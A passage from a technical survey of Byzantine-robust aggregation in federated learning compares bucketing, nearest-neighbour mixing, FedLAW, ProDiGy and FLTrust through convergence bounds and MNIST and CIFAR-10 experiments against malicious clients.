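In their paper on the truncated-quadratic loss, Wang and colleagues note that mixing improves the proved coefficient only when f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ). This threshold is about 9.4% for the median and cannot exceed one ninth for any rule.

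Allouah and colleagues object to bucketing for two reasons. First, it reduces the variance only on average over shuffles. A shuffle that groups equal updates together doesn't reduce it at all, which gives attackers their best opportunity. Second, bucketing multiplies the malicious share by s in the worst case, so s can be at most n/(2f). The first objection matters little in the ±1 example, where only 1.5% of shuffles were bad. The second is harder to avoid, because once more than a quarter of clients are malicious, s must be 1 and bucketing has no effect.

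Mixing requires more computation. The server must compare every pair of updates, as it does for Krum, so the work grows with the square of the number of clients.

### Five attacks on 17 clients

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious. They drew each honest client's mix of digits from a distribution that concentrates each digit on a few clients. The clients used momentum and trained for 800 rounds. The attacks were "A Little Is Enough", inner-product manipulation, label flipping, sign flipping and mimic, with the first two tuned for maximum damage. The table gives each combination's percentage accuracy under the attack that hurt it most, averaged over five runs.

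| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |

Without attackers, averaging reached 98.03% accuracy, so even the best combination lost 19 percentage points. All these figures are the highest accuracy at any point in a run, and a server without test data could not identify that point.

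The median and the trimmed mean have the same score after bucketing because s = 2 gives nine buckets, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median. Four malicious buckets out of nine is also close to the most that any rule can tolerate, so this setting is a difficult test for bucketing.

Mixing was not always best for the geometric median. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the geometric median scored 92.01% alone, 81.26% after mixing and 39.83% after bucketing. Under sign flipping, it scored 91.30% after bucketing and 86.33% after mixing. But a server cannot choose which attack it faces, and mixing had the highest worst-case score for all four rules.

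The theory explains these gains poorly. With 4/17 of the clients malicious, mixing worsens the proved coefficient, and the trimmed mean has a coefficient of the right order without mixing. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the improvement.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate test with 20 clients on MNIST, with half the data sorted by digit. The malicious clients used inner-product manipulation with oversized updates. Rules with bucketing failed with more than four malicious clients, while rules with mixing stayed accurate with up to nine. Mixing also failed when six clients were malicious and more than 80% of the data was sorted. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to malicious updates entering the neighbour averages as honest clients move further apart.

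### Convergence with exact gradients

A bound on the error of one aggregate leads to a bound on the trained model. Let the server take steps of size 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant of the honest objective F_H, and let e be the distance between the aggregate and the honest gradient in some round. Smoothness gives

F_H(θ_new) ≤ F_H(θ) − (1/(2L)) (‖∇F_H(θ)‖² − e²).

Under (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, a rule with coefficient κ has e² ≤ κ(G² + B²‖∇F_H(θ)‖²). The loss therefore falls as long as (1 − κB²)‖∇F_H(θ)‖² is larger than κG². Adding up T rounds gives the theorem that Allouah and colleagues proved in *Robust Distributed Learning*. If κB² < 1, the average of ‖∇F_H‖² over the rounds is at most

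κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(F_H(θ_0) − F_min)/((1 − κB²)T).

The first term is the error floor, and the second shrinks as 1/T. The loss need not be convex. If it is strongly convex with smallest curvature μ, progress is exponential:

F_H(θ_T) − F_min ≤ κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) + (F_H(θ_0) − F_min) · exp(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)T).

The bound depends on the malicious fraction through κ. G affects only the floor, while B raises the floor and slows training. With one malicious client in 100 and the median after mixing, κ is 0.41. Increasing B² from 0 to 1 then raises the floor from 0.41G² to 0.70G², and guaranteeing the same progress takes 1.7 times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in experiments, but their paper left open whether it is unavoidable for every robust algorithm.

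When κ takes its smallest possible value, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 is equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²), where 1/(2 + B²) is the breakdown point from the impossibility proof. After mixing, κ is a constant multiple of that smallest value, so the error floor has the best possible order, but the guarantee holds only up to a smaller fraction of malicious clients.

The floor vanishes when κB² < 1 and G = 0, the case in which one model fits every honest client. Otherwise, it vanishes only when κ = 0, which requires f = 0 and a rule that returns the plain average. For clients with convex losses, Allouah and colleagues also give a bound that uses the gradients at the optimum in place of G. Its floor is 3κ/μ times the average squared size of those gradients, provided that κ(3L_max/μ − 1) ≤ 1, where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss.

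### Noise, local steps and absent clients

Clients usually compute gradients on small batches, which adds noise of variance σ². If they sent these gradients directly, the same argument would give an error floor of order κ(G² + σ²), since attackers can make their updates look like the result of this noise as well as of differences between clients. Momentum at the clients averages the noise out over time.

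For training with momentum, *Fixing by Mixing* gives a bound with B = 0, a fixed step size and a matching momentum coefficient. The expected squared gradient norm is at most 36κG² plus terms that vanish with T. The slowest of these is of order

σ √((κ + 1/(n − f)) / T).

The 1/(n − f) reflects the usual noise reduction from averaging over honest clients. Adding honest clients does not remove the κ beside it unless the malicious fraction also falls. Gradient noise therefore lengthens training without raising the error floor. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for bucketing, but their bound also averages over random shuffles, so some randomness remains even with exact gradients.

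Local steps add the drift described earlier, in which each client moves towards its own minimum. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed clients that take several exact gradient steps per round, with B = 0. They divide the step size by the number of local steps and by T^(1/3), so the drift shrinks with longer training. The remaining floor is 90κG², of the same order as with one step, but the other terms shrink only as 1/T^(2/3). Local steps also help when gradients are noisy, because an honest client's update after K local steps is roughly an average of K noisy gradients, which leaves less noise to disguise malicious updates (*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, 2024).

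If only some clients take part in each round, the malicious share varies by chance. If a server samples 10 of 100 clients and 10 of the 100 are malicious, the sample contains an average of one malicious client per round, but about 6% of rounds have three or more. A rule that tolerates four fails about once in 1,500 rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* therefore derives a sufficient condition on the sample size. Its guarantee requires the rule to tolerate a larger malicious fraction in the sample than exists among all clients. Under that condition the floor is again of order κG², where κ is now the coefficient for the sampled clients.

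### Guessing the number of malicious clients

The trimmed mean, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing all need a value for f, so the server has to make a guess, f̂. Chen and colleagues proved that training can diverge if f̂ is too low. This can happen with the trimmed mean because the server discards only the f̂ largest values, so if attackers send more than f̂ huge values, at least one stays in the average.

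A guess that is too high costs accuracy. A rule built to withstand f̂ malicious clients must ignore any f̂ updates that stand apart from an otherwise unanimous group, even if they are honest. The lower bound on κ therefore rises from f/(n − 2f) to

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 16 clients and no attackers, this minimum is 0 for f̂ = 0, 0.33 for f̂ = 4 and 0.78 for f̂ = 7. Chen and colleagues proved that Krum after mixing comes within a factor of 84 of the minimum, and that the trained model's error floor is of the same order multiplied by G². The medians don't require a guess f̂, but their error is as large as if the guess were high. For example, with 16 clients, the coordinate-wise median is the trimmed mean with f̂ = 7.

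Chen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean. Malicious clients sent Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for strongly and weakly non-IID data.

| Guess f̂ | No attackers, strong | No attackers, weak | Four attackers, strong | Four attackers, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
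| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

Missing one of four attackers ruined training. Guarding against seven nonexistent attackers led to a loss of 22 points on strongly non-IID data, but only two when clients were similar. A server with similar clients can therefore overestimate the number of attackers with little loss. When clients differ greatly, the server has no safe default because overestimating and underestimating both do substantial harm.

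### Dropping distant updates instead of shortening them

Centered clipping needs no groups and did well in the digit experiments, and Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommended it. The bias that Wang and colleagues found in it weakens that recommendation. If a quarter of the clients are malicious, the first pass can move the estimate away from the mean of the honest updates by 0.43 of their standard deviation, even when the server starts exactly at that mean. Further passes can increase the distance to 0.71 standard deviations, where the pull of the honest clients balances the attack.

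The clipped updates cause this bias because each keeps a pull of fixed length however far away it lies. Wang and colleagues remove the pull with a truncated-quadratic loss, which grows quadratically up to a distance r and is flat beyond it. The server repeats

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v), summing only over updates within distance r of v.

An update further away than r has no influence at all. The prescribed radius is

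r² = ((n − f)/f) (D² + V),

where V is the honest variance and D the distance from v to the honest mean. The server knows neither, so it estimates the mean by the coordinate-wise median and the variance from the typical distance to that median.

Honest clients can fall outside the radius too. If v is exactly the honest mean, Chebyshev's inequality limits their number to f. With five malicious clients among 20, the rule could ignore up to five of the 15 honest clients, those with the most unusual data.

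Both rules have the same proved coefficient, 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))) with δ = f/n. At δ = ¼ it is 7.5, compared with 4.5 for the trimmed mean. Because the coefficient does not favor either rule, the case for the new one is based on the exact bias formula for clipping and on experiments. The next table shows accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks, with half of the MNIST data and 40% of the CIFAR-10 data sorted by class. Wang and colleagues used the Huber loss to represent centered clipping because the two are equivalent.

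| Rule | MNIST, 5 of 20 malicious | MNIST, 7 of 20 malicious | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated quadratic | 95.03 | 91.54 | 68.24 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.08 | 57.84 | 51.23 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.92 | 31.69 | 46.76 |
| Huber | 9.82 | 9.82 | 42.19 |

The truncated quadratic's advantage comes from attacks with large updates, including inner-product manipulation, which Wang and colleagues scaled up so that its updates were longer than honest ones. Huber clipping did slightly better against subtle attacks. With seven malicious clients on MNIST, it scored 96.02% under mimic and 94.33% under "A Little Is Enough", compared with 94.05% and 91.54% for the truncated quadratic. Malicious updates in these two attacks lie within the radius, so the truncated quadratic averages them in. It may also drop honest updates that clipping would only have shortened.

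The rule also needs a value for f. In tests, setting f to its maximum, just under half of the clients, gave about the same accuracy as using the true number of malicious clients, although the proved coefficient grows with the chosen value.

### Attackers who can only change labels

All of these guarantees hold even if a malicious client can send any update. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied a weaker attacker, who can falsify any share of the labels in the client's data but must follow the training procedure exactly. Their example is a secure email system in which some users mark spam as legitimate but don't control the software that computes the updates.

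An attacker who can only change labels can do limited damage. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the gradient for one example is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, multiplied by the input. Changing the label cannot make the length of that difference exceed √2. Peng and colleagues assume that every poisoned gradient lies within some distance A of the honest mean gradient, which they proved for softmax regression and checked in experiments with neural networks.

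Plain averaging then differs from the honest mean by at most (f/n)A, because the malicious clients have only f/n of the weight. A robust rule can differ from it by √κ·G. With 10% of clients malicious and the lowest possible κ, averaging has the smaller bound when A is below 3.5G. For the coordinate-wise median, which has a proved κ of 5.06, the threshold is about 22G. When honest clients hold very different data, G is already large, and false labels may not move a gradient much further from the mean than the differences among honest clients do.

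Peng and colleagues proved that averaging has a smaller error bound than leading robust rules when the data is sufficiently non-IID. In that case, the error of averaging is of the best possible order, whatever the fraction of poisoned clients. Their analysis covers noisy gradients with momentum, and their experiments with 10% of clients poisoned agreed with it. They also found that LFighter, which defends against false labels by discarding small, dense clusters of gradients, worked well only when clients had similar data.

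Wang and colleagues' label-flipping tests partly support this. With five of 20 clients malicious on half-sorted MNIST, the Huber rule, which averages all updates within its radius, scored 97.19%, more than any other rule they tested. With seven malicious clients, its score fell to 86.87%, below the median's 92.87%. Huber is a rough stand-in for plain averaging, and the clients' half-sorted data may not differ enough for the theorem to apply.

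A server operator can rely on averaging only when certain that attackers cannot alter the training software. That condition may hold at a hospital that runs a locked system on records with some wrong diagnoses, but it does not hold on a phone whose owner can modify the app.

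## Weights learned during training: FedLAW

In each round, the median, Krum and the trimmed mean use only that round's updates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces FedLAW, in which the server instead optimises the weights together with the model. The researchers developed it because removing malicious clients can leave some classes scarce among the remaining clients, which equal weights do not correct.

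### The objective and its two limits

FedLAW minimises

Σ w_i F_i(θ) over both θ and w,

where the weights sum to 1, each lies between 0 and a cap t, and at most s of them are non-zero. The limit s makes the server drop at least n − s clients. The cap stops it from giving all the weight to a few of the others. The product st must be at least 1, or the weights cannot sum to 1.

If f is known, the server can set s = n − f and t = 1/(n − f). At most n − f weights are then non-zero, and none exceeds 1/(n − f), so they can sum to 1 only if exactly n − f are non-zero and each equals 1/(n − f). The server therefore gives every client it keeps the same weight and only chooses which f clients to drop.

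The experiments used a slightly looser cap, t = 1/(s − 10). With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, s is 120 and t is 1/110. A client's weight can exceed an equal share by only 9%, although up to ten of the 120 clients can get zero weight. Any improvement in accuracy must therefore come mostly from which clients FedLAW keeps, rather than how it weights them.

### One round

Let η be the step size for the model and β the step size for the weights. All weights start at 1/n.

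1. The server sends out the model θ, and each client returns its gradient g_i.
2. The server takes a step with the current weights to get a provisional model, θ̃ = θ − η Σ w_i g_i, and sends it out.
3. Each client returns its loss ℓ_i and its gradient g̃_i at the provisional model.
4. The server computes a score for each client, u_i = η⟨g_i, Σ w_j g̃_j⟩ − ℓ_i, and moves the weight to h_i = w_i + βu_i.
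5. It projects h onto the allowed weights, which means finding the closest vector that satisfies all the limits.
6. It returns to θ and takes the step again with the new weights and the gradients from step 1.

The score is minus the derivative of Σ w_j F_j(θ − η Σ w_i g_i) with respect to w_i. Its first term is high when a client's gradient points in the same direction as the combined gradient at the provisional model, and its second term lowers the score of clients with high loss.

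The first part matters when malicious clients reverse their gradients but report normal losses. Parsa and colleagues compared FedLAW with a version that updates the weights from losses alone, using MNIST and ten clients, four of them malicious. Both versions eventually suppressed the attackers, but FedLAW suppressed those that reversed their gradients sooner.

For the projection, take h = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1) with s = 3 and t = 0.5. The server keeps the three largest values and sets the others to zero. The three sum to 1.2, so it subtracts 0.2/3 from each:

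(0.433, 0.333, 0.233, 0, 0).

All three lie between 0 and 0.5, so the projection is finished. With t = 0.4, the first value would be 0.4, the cap, and the other two would sum to 0.6, giving (0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0, 0). With t = 1/3, all three would equal 1/3.

### Honest clients with high loss

Minimising over the weights favours clients whose loss is low. In the example with three honest clients at 0, 0 and 6, the combined gradient is zero at the equal-weight optimum, so the scores there depend only on the losses. If the server sets s = 2 and t = ½ to allow for one malicious client, it drops the client at 6, which has the highest loss.

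With s = 3 and t still ½, this client's weight still falls a little each round until it reaches zero. For losses of this form, the lowest value of the objective over θ is half the weighted variance of the clients' minima. FedLAW therefore searches for the group of clients whose minima are closest together, within the limits on the weights, much as Krum does.

A client can also have high loss when its gradient agrees with the others'. If some of its labels are wrong, for example, its loss stays high even at the model that works best for all clients. The score multiplies the inner product, which measures gradient agreement, by the step size η. At the experiments' step size of 0.01, an extra loss of 0.1 therefore cancels an advantage of 10 in the inner product.

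The main protection for such clients is the combination of t and s. With t = 1/(n − f), the server drops exactly f clients, so a client with hard data keeps its full weight unless it is among the f lowest scorers. A server that allows for more attackers can therefore lose more honest clients. Losing them works against the stated aim of serving scarce classes, since clients with poorly learned classes have high losses. Objectives that give high-loss clients more weight have the opposite effect.

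### False losses

The server cannot check the losses that clients report. Suppose all honest clients send the gradient g and an attacker sends −g. This lowers the attacker's score by at most 2η‖g‖², which is 0.02 when η = 0.01 and g has length 1. The attacker can cancel this by reporting a loss that is 0.02 too low.

Parsa and colleagues propose that the server first discard clients whose reported losses are abnormally low. This would catch an attacker who reports a loss of 0 when everyone else reports 2, but not one who under-reports by 0.02 if honest losses vary by more than that. They argue that such an attacker gains weight only briefly, because a larger weight makes its disagreement with honest clients more visible. But the combined gradient in the score includes the attacker's own contribution, which raises its score as its weight grows. In their test of this attack, under-reporting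 delayed but did not prevent the collapse of the malicious clients' weights.

The impossibility proof still applies to FedLAW even though it collects clients' losses, because an attacker that trains honestly on invented data reports losses consistent with that data.

### The resilience theorem

For small steps, the objective that sets the weights is approximately

Σ w_i(F_i − η‖g_i‖²) + (η/2) Σ Σ w_i w_j ‖g_i − g_j‖².

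FedLAW favours clients with low losses and similar gradients, but it also favours large gradients. Malicious clients could exploit this by all sending the same very large gradient. The theorem therefore assumes that no malicious gradient is larger in norm than the largest honest one, a limit the server can approximately enforce by clipping gradients.

The theorem also requires n ≥ 2f + 2, smooth losses, bounded sampling noise, correctly reported losses and weights that exactly minimise the objective in each round. It bounds three kinds of difference between honest clients. G² is the average squared distance of their expected gradients from the mean ḡ, K² limits how far their squared lengths differ from that of ḡ, and ε is the average deviation of their expected losses from the mean loss. Let L be the largest smoothness constant. Without sampling noise, the expected aggregate differs from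 ḡ by at most

ζ = √(2f[ε/η + C + ηL(G² + K²)/2]) + 2fG/√(n − f),

where C = 2G² + 4fK²/(n − f). Noise adds further terms, and the full bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen δ. If ζ is smaller than ‖ḡ‖, the expected aggregate still points in broadly the right direction.

This guarantee is weak for large federations because the bound ζ grows with the number of malicious clients as well as their share. With 80 malicious clients among 200, ζ is at least 32G even if ε and K are zero, while the corresponding bound for the coordinate-wise median is 6G. Because no gradient is longer than M, replacing up to f honest gradients with malicious ones moves the average of any n − f equally weighted clients by at most 2fM/(n − f), or 1.33M here. The theorem improves on this simple bound only if G is below about M/24.

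The step size must also be at most C/(2L‖ḡ‖²). As honest clients become identical and noise vanishes, C goes to zero, and so does the largest step the theorem allows, even though this should be the easiest case. A small step makes ε/η large, although Parsa and colleagues report that ε is typically very small even when clients hold very different data.

A second theorem allows attackers to report any non-negative false losses. It adds fm/(n − f) to ε, where m is the average honest loss. With f = 80 attackers among n = 200 clients, η = 0.01 and m = 1, this term alone raises ζ above 100. The guarantee is then useless unless the honest gradient is longer than ζ. The added term shrinks, however, as the model fits the honest data.

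### What training converges to

The convergence theorem requires a fixed η below 1/L and a β that shrinks to zero, slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. It also assumes that the bias ζ and variance V of the aggregate converge to limits. For smooth losses, these conditions bound the long-run average of the squared gradient norm. Parsa and colleagues summarise the bound as being of order ζ² + V. If the losses are also strongly convex, the gap to the minimum has a similar bound with an extra term for the variance of clients' gradients.

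The size of this neighbourhood depends on the attackers' remaining influence, gradient noise and the differences between clients, and training for more rounds does not shrink it. The summary leaves out a term proportional to ζ√(K² + noise), which is larger than ζ² when ζ is small. The bound also loosens as η approaches 1/L.

The gradient in this theorem is that of the learned objective Σ w_i F_i, not the honest objective F_H. If FedLAW gives zero weight to the client at 6 in the example above, training settles at θ = 0, where the gradient of the learned objective is zero but the gradient of the honest objective is −2. The theorem can therefore hold even when an honest client has no weight.

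By the theorem, the weights also converge to a critical point of the weight objective. This is a weak guarantee when t = 1/s, the setting used in the proof, because every allowed set of weights is then isolated from the others and so is technically a critical point. In this setting, a kept client has weight 1/s and a dropped one has 0, so a dropped client can return only if its score beats a kept client's by more than 1/(sβ). This threshold grows without limit as β shrinks, so if the scores stay bounded, the selection eventually stops changing, whichever clients it contains.

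Parsa and colleagues nevertheless apply the resilience bound to the final weights. The bound requires the best possible weights, which convergence to a critical point does not guarantee. The looser cap in the experiments may help in practice because it lets small differences in score build up over many rounds.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments divided 200 clients into ten groups, one for each class. An image went to its own class's group with probability q and otherwise to one of the other nine. Malicious clients filled one group before the next, so when 40% of clients were malicious, they made up four entire groups. With q = 0.9, honest clients held about 7% of the images in those four classes. Capping each client's weight at 9% above an equal share can do little to correct this imbalance.

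The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST with q = 0.9 and 40% of clients malicious, averaged over five runs. The backdoor attack adds a black square to training images and gives them random labels. In the double attack, half of the attackers reverse their gradients starting in the second round, and the other half send noisy parameters starting in the fifth.

| Attack | FedLAW | Best other robust rule | Plain averaging |
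|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 87.45 | 87.53 (Bulyan) | 56.11 |
| Reversed gradients | 87.41 | 83.80 (Bulyan) | 10.00 |
| Backdoor | 87.88 | 81.45 (centered clipping) | 79.74 |
| Double | 87.47 | 85.47 (Bulyan) | 68.28 |
| A Little Is Enough | 70.10 | 82.69 (clipping with bucketing) | 84.22 |

FedLAW was clearly ahead in three rows and level with Bulyan in the first, although Bulyan's guarantee does not cover this many attackers. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, FedLAW scored 14 points below plain averaging. It may keep the attack's inconspicuous updates and drop unusual honest clients. If it kept all 80 attackers, they would hold about two thirds of the weight, compared with 40% under averaging. Parsa and colleagues argue that updates aligned with the honest mean can do little damage, but this result does not support that claim.

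The failure depended on the share of malicious clients. With 20% malicious, FedLAW scored 89.51% and averaging scored 88.54%. With 30%, FedLAW was less than one percentage point behind averaging. With q = 0.6 and 40% malicious, FedLAW scored 86.88% under the same attack, while averaging scored 90.16%. In that setting, the geometric median also beat FedLAW under the double attack, 93.58% to 92.31%.

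On CIFAR-10, with 40% malicious clients flipping labels, FedLAW scored 70.52% at q = 0.6, compared with 62.20% for Bulyan, the next best method. At q = 0.9, FedLAW scored 58.86% and Bulyan 53.57%. When the attackers reversed their gradients instead, FedLAW scored 59.38% at q = 0.9 and Bulyan 56.24%. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, Parsa and colleagues describe FedLAW as performing as well as the strongest competing methods.

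FedLAW still excluded some honest clients. Under the double attack on CIFAR-10 with q = 0.9 and 40% malicious clients, it detected 89.9% of attackers, and 84.8% of the clients it excluded were malicious. So it excluded about 13 of the 120 honest clients and missed about eight attackers. On MNIST with q = 0.6 and 10% malicious clients, it missed about six of 20 attackers and excluded about six honest clients instead.

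In these tests, Parsa and colleagues gave FedLAW the true number of attackers. They chose β by accuracy on held-out validation data, which a server without trusted data would not have. Under label flipping with q = 0.9 and 40% malicious clients, accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 87.7% on MNIST and from 53.9% to 59.7% on CIFAR-10 as β varied between 0.00001 and 0.01. When the number of attackers is unknown, the researchers suggest starting with s = n and reducing s gradually.

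### Two exchanges per round

In each FedLAW round, every client downloads two models and uploads two sets of gradients. The method is meant for a moderate number of institutions that take part in every round, since a phone might disconnect between the exchanges. Parsa and colleagues argue that faster convergence makes up for the extra communication, and they report higher accuracy than rival methods after the same number of exchanges. However, the main accuracy results appear to compare methods after the same number of model updates (200 on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10), in which case FedLAW used twice as many exchanges as its rivals.

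On CIFAR-10, the weights typically settled within the first 20 rounds. A server could perhaps skip the second exchange after that, but it would then miss clients that started attacking later.

### ProDiGy: scoring closeness and dissimilarity

*ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) proposes a method that needs only one exchange and no reported losses. It calculates new weights from the gradients in every round. It treats closeness to other clients as a sign of honesty, but too much closeness as a sign of collusion.

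For each client, the server sorts the other n − 1 by squared distance. It ignores the nearest f − 1 and the farthest f, adds up the remaining squared distances and takes the inverse as the closeness score. With ten clients and f = 3, this score uses the third to sixth nearest neighbours. The dissimilarity score is the standard deviation of the gradients of the client and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their mean gradient. The server multiplies the two scores, sets the f lowest products to zero and weights the other clients in proportion to their products.

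If all f attackers send the same gradient, their dissimilarity score is zero and the server removes them. This works against the "A Little Is Enough" attack, in which the malicious updates are identical. But with f = 2, two honest clients with identical data would also score zero. Attackers might escape the penalty by adding small differences to their updates. Ergisi and colleagues leave the search for the best such attack to future work. They also leave theoretical guarantees to future work, so ProDiGy has no proved error floor.

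FedLAW was compared with other robust rules strengthened by nearest-neighbour mixing. In both settings below, 30% of clients were malicious and each client took ten local steps. The CIFAR-10 data was strongly non-IID, and the FEMNIST clients used momentum.

| Dataset and attack | ProDiGy | Best rule with mixing | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients, A Little Is Enough | 66.14 | 23.74 | 14.48 |
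| CIFAR-10, 10 clients, sign flipping | 61.46 | 69.37 | 10.00 |
| FEMNIST, 100 clients, A Little Is Enough | 87.54 | 22.37 | 4.03 |
| FEMNIST, 100 clients, sign flipping | 79.23 | 82.90 | 87.32 |

ProDiGy's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of FedLAW's. It performed best against small, coordinated changes but fell behind under sign flipping. In the CIFAR-10 runs with strongly non-IID data, some malicious gradients were closer to an honest gradient than other honest gradients were, so distances could not separate the two groups. FedLAW also uses losses and the direction of the combined gradient, which may explain why it handles reversed gradients better. The two papers used different networks, data splits and attack strengths, so we cannot tell from their accuracy figures which method is better overall.

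## Weights from agreement with trusted server data: FLTrust

FedLAW and ProDiGy use only what clients send, so an attacker who trains honestly on invented data can still pass for an unusual honest client. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) proposed weighting each client by how well its update agrees with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset, which attackers cannot forge. They argue that about 100 examples are enough, so the server's operator can collect and label them by hand. Google, for example, had employees type on its keyboard app to create such a dataset for next-word prediction.

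FLTrust depends on the trusted data resembling the clients' combined data. If the two differ, honest clients can lose their weight in the aggregate even without an attack.

### One round with three clients

In each round the server trains a copy of the current model on the trusted dataset, as a client would, and gets an update x_0. It then processes the client updates x_1, …, x_n in four steps.

1. It computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and its own, cos_i = ⟨x_i, x_0⟩ / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_0‖). This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a perpendicular one and −1 for the opposite one.
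2. It sets negative cosines to zero. The result is the client's trust score, s_i = max(0, cos_i).
3. It rescales every client update to the length of x_0.
4. It averages the rescaled updates in proportion to their scores:

x = Σ w_i (‖x_0‖/‖x_i‖) x_i, where w_i = s_i / Σ s_j.

Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0) and three clients respond.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
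| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Honest B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.43 |

All the updates already have length 1, so the result is

[0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8)] / 1.4 ≈ (0.71, 0).

The average of the honest updates is (0.4, 0.8). Both honest updates raise the second parameter, but the combined update leaves it unchanged, because B gets zero weight and the attacker's update cancels A's contribution. Plain averaging of all three would give (0.47, 0.27), which is closer to the honest average. But if the attacker made its update 100 times longer, plain averaging would give about (20, −26), while FLTrust's result would stay the same.

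B is excluded only because of the server's direction. If the trusted data had been representative and x_0 had pointed along (0.4, 0.8), both honest clients would have had a cosine of 0.89 with it, and the attacker −0.45. The combined update would then have pointed exactly along the honest average.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust without each step, using MNIST with 100 clients. When the server skipped the rescaling, an attack with enlarged updates cut accuracy to 6%. When it kept negative cosines instead of setting them to zero, accuracy fell from 95% to 72% even without attackers. This drop could occur only if some honest updates had negative cosines, so FLTrust must have given some honest clients zero weight in this test, although the paper does not report how many.

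### Where training comes to rest

The combined update is an average of vectors of length ‖x_0‖, so it cannot be longer than x_0. If the model reaches a minimum of the loss on the trusted data, x_0 is zero and training stops, whatever the clients send.

In the one-parameter example with honest clients at 0, 0 and 6, suppose the loss on the trusted data has its minimum at b, between 0 and 6. Client updates that move the model towards b have a cosine of 1 with the server's update, and the others have a cosine of −1. FLTrust drops the updates with a cosine of −1 and rescales the rest to the length of the server's update, so the combined update equals the server's own. Training therefore ends at b, which matches the honest optimum of 2 only if b = 2.

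Clients have more influence on the result when the model is large. A neural network can fit 100 images with many different parameter settings, and the directions of the clients' updates affect which of these it reaches. This probably explains why FLTrust reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, while a model that the server trained only on its 100 trusted images reached 79%.

### A theorem for any number of malicious clients

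Cao and colleagues give a convergence theorem with no limit on the number of malicious clients. It requires a smooth, strongly convex expected loss F, one local step per round and gradients that rarely take extreme values. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ_t − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖ + 12ηΔ_1/ρ,

Δ_1 = σ_1 √(2/m) √(d log 6 + log(3/δ)).

Here θ* is the minimum of F, η the step size, m the number of trusted examples, d the number of parameters, and σ_1 a measure of gradient noise at the minimum. The second term is the error floor. It grows with √d and falls roughly as 1/√m, so four times as many trusted examples would halve it. For 100,000 parameters and 100 trusted examples, Δ_1 is about 60σ_1, too large to be informative.

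The theorem assumes that the trusted dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from one distribution. This rules out non-IID clients, although five of the six datasets in the paper's experiments were non-IID. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) notes this assumption and gives a bound for non-IID data, but the bound applies to a different method, which checks each client against a criterion specific to that client.

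The proof uses the assumption only to show that the server's gradient is close to the gradient of F. The only property of honest clients it uses is one that every client with positive weight has, which is that the client's update has a positive cosine with the server's update and the same length. The bound would be the same even if every honest client had zero weight.

There is also a problem in the proof itself. With μ the smallest curvature of F and L its smoothness constant, the contraction factor is

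1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24ηΔ_2 + 2ηL,

where Δ_2 is another term that shrinks as m grows. The bound falls over time only if this factor is below 1. But the proof sets η = μ/(2L²), which makes the last term μ/L, and the first and last terms then always add up to more than 1. At μ/L = 0.1 they add up to 1.10. The bound therefore grows with every round, and the floor is never reached, however large the trusted dataset is. Other step sizes do not fix this.

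A tighter proof could not cover every case either. The weights sum to 1 even if all the scores are tiny, so if every client is malicious, the attackers control the whole update. Suppose F(θ) = ½‖θ‖², the server knows the exact gradient, and every client sends an update with cosine ε. Then

‖θ_new‖² = (1 − 2ηε + η²) ‖θ‖².

If ε is positive but below η/2, the model moves further from the optimum in every round. A convergence guarantee for FLTrust would have to assume that enough honest clients agree with the server.

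Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) observed this limit in an experiment in *Federated Art Chase*. Ten non-IID clients fine-tuned the last layer of a sketch classifier, and the malicious ones tried to plant a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the model predict a class of the attacker's choice. With 30% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 21.9% of test images under FedAvg and 1.8% under FLTrust. With half malicious, the figures were 31.3% and 4.0%. When every client was malicious, FLTrust gave no protection. The trusted dataset suited the task unusually well because it had 100 drawings from each of the ten classes, taken from the same pool as the starting model's training data.

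### The size and class mix of the trusted data

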